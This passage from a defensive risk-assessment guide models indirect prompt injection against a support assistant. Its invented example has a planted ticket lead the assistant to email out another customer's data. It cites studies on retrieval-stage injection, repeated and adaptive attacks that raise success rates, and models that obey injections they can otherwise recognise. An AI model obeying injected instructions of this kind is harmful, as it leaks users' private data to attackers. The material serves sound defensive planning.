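The tables don't show which control to build first. A rough estimate can help with that. Take the top row of the retrieval table, where a planted ticket causes the assistant to email out another customer's details. For one ticket, the earlier product of conditional chances gains a factor for ingestion:

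P(leak) = P(ingested) × P(retrieved | ingested) × P(obeyed | retrieved) × P(sent out | obeyed)

The four starting values in this example are invented. The spam filter lets 80% of hostile tickets into the store. Within a week, a quarter of those are retrieved for another customer's question. The assistant then follows the ticket's instructions 2% of the time. Staff check half the replies before they go out and catch every leak in those, so a leaking reply has a 50% chance of being sent. The product is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one leak per 500 hostile tickets. If the attacker files 100 tickets and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%.

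| Change | Risk per ticket | Risk over 100 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 18% |
| Spam filter admits 40% instead of 80% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Questions retrieve 12.5% instead of 25% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Assistant obeys 1% instead of 2% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Staff check 75% of replies instead of 50% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| All four of these | 0.0125% | 1.2% |
| No channel to the attacker | 0 | 0 |

Halving any one factor halves the risk per ticket, so the company should pick the one that is cheapest to halve and hardest for an attacker to restore. Closing the channel is the only change that removes this risk regardless of the other factors, but the assistant could still give a false answer.

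The zero is also correct only if the engineers found every route. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they missed one, in which case the risk is as high as before. The chance of a leak over 100 tickets is then 5% of 18%, or 0.9%, and almost all of the remaining risk depends on how well they checked. Looking for missed routes would probably reduce the risk more than another small improvement to the spam filter.

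#### Why the factors move together

The formula holds only if all four values describe the same text. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how easily this condition can fail. They added hostile text to product descriptions in a shopping assistant that searched, reranked the results and recommended products. When they placed the edited description directly among the ten candidates, a plain order to obey moved it from tenth place to about fourth. When the system had to find the edited description, the description stayed in the top ten only 59% of the time, because the added order made it match the question less closely.

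Persuasive text written by another language model stayed in the top ten at least 87% of the time. Attacks built by gradient-guided optimisation succeeded in less than 2% of full runs. Yin and colleagues used a small Qwen model as both the reranker and the answering model, partly because it is easy to fool, so the success rates don't carry over to a stronger assistant. The steps probably still depend on each other in a stronger assistant, though. If a company measures retrieval with an ordinary ticket and obedience with a blunt command, multiplying the two rates doesn't give the success rate of either attack.

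The chance that a model obeys an injected instruction also varies widely with the model and the instruction. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, one retrieved document that told the model to answer "Yes" succeeded nearly every time on most of the 11 models tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% in similar scenarios, since a 2.3% rate would give about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

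#### What repetition does

The 18% figure assumed that each ticket is an independent try. We can check that assumption against several published tests that give the success rate for both one attempt and many. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these rates for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* for an older model, and VentureBeat for Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without added safeguards. The fourth column shows the success rate expected if attempts were independent, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the one-attempt rate and *k* is the number of attempts.

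| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rate is lower every time. The most likely reason is that attacks succeed quickly in some test scenarios and never in others, and an average hides the difference. The lower rate is little reassurance to the invented company, which has only a handful of scenarios and doesn't know which kind they are. If refund questions are a weak scenario, an attack may succeed within the first few tickets. The setting matters as much as the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same Opus 4.6 failed.

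Low success rates don't discourage attackers when attempts take little effort. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Only 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, but there were 8,648 successes, with some against every model. The competitors could see the full conversation, which an outsider filing tickets can't.

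#### What adaptation does

An attacker who revises an injection after each failure, instead of repeating it unchanged, raises the chance that the model will obey it on the next attempt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested injections from real websites on browser agents. The unchanged injections succeeded on a few percent of tasks. When a program revised each one using the agent's response, the average success rate across agents reached 79%.

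If an attacker could do as well against the support assistant, the invented 2% would become 79%. With the other three factors unchanged, the risk per ticket would rise from 0.2% to 7.9%, and ten tickets would give a 56% chance of a leak. The program in *BrowseSafe++* had far more feedback than the ticket form provides. But if the company uses a commercial model, an attacker can use the same one to build a rough copy of the assistant and test tickets on it, so the company would see only the ticket that worked.

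Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that every model they tested became less resistant to prompt injection as the attacker's models improved. Defences improve too. Anthropic reports that new safeguards cut the success rate of its own adaptive attacker against Opus 4.5 in a browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. Because the rate changes as attacks and defences improve, a company that writes "2%" into its estimate should put the date beside it.

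For the same reason, it should measure whether the assistant follows injected instructions while doing its normal work. Some models in *BrowseSafe++* recognised an injection when asked to look for one, then followed the same injection while doing a task.

The estimate is still useful for comparing controls. With the adaptive figure, halving the retrieval factor reduces the risk per ticket from 7.9% to about 4%, while closing the channel reduces it to zero. A fortyfold error in one of the inputs invalidates the 18% figure but doesn't change the ranking of the controls.

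### Events that should reopen the model

Adding a source can change who the store's least trusted author is. The catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues lists four poisoning risks as reduced only while all documents come from inside the company. If the company starts indexing a public user forum, the reviewer has to redo the writer and access columns for the retrieval store and rerun the tests from a new forum account.

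A new tool can reopen a channel assumed closed in the estimate. If the assistant can now create shared documents, the zero in the estimate is not justified until someone checks who can open them. The same applies when the vendor of an existing tool adds a feature.

A new embedding model changes the rankings, so a planted ticket that used to come sixth may now come second. It also creates another full set of vectors. The old set stays in backups, and perhaps on a live server if nobody deletes the old index. An inverter for the old model still works on those old vectors. Chunk lengths often change at the same time, which affects how much of each chunk an attacker could recover.

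When a new person or model will read the logs, the reviewer needs to know which restricted pages the traces would let them read. If the reader is a model, the reviewer also needs to know what it can do afterwards and who sees its output. Everyone overlooked the triage model because its developers thought of it as a reporting tool.

A new vendor has its own copies of the data, backups, support staff and retention period. Switching to a new answering model from the same vendor takes less work, but the company should remeasure how likely the model is to obey injected instructions.

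The filter that Nouyep and colleagues built would miss a new embedding model, log reader or vector supplier. To notice those, the company can tie each event to a step that already requires approval, such as giving a service account access to a new folder, changing the model's name in a settings file, adding a user to the tracing dashboard, or signing a contract. An engineer can set up a free trial in an afternoon without a contract, so the company should also block its servers from sending data to any address that isn't on an approved list. An engineer who wants to try a new tracing product then has to ask for its address to be added, and the reviewer sees the request before any prompts are sent.
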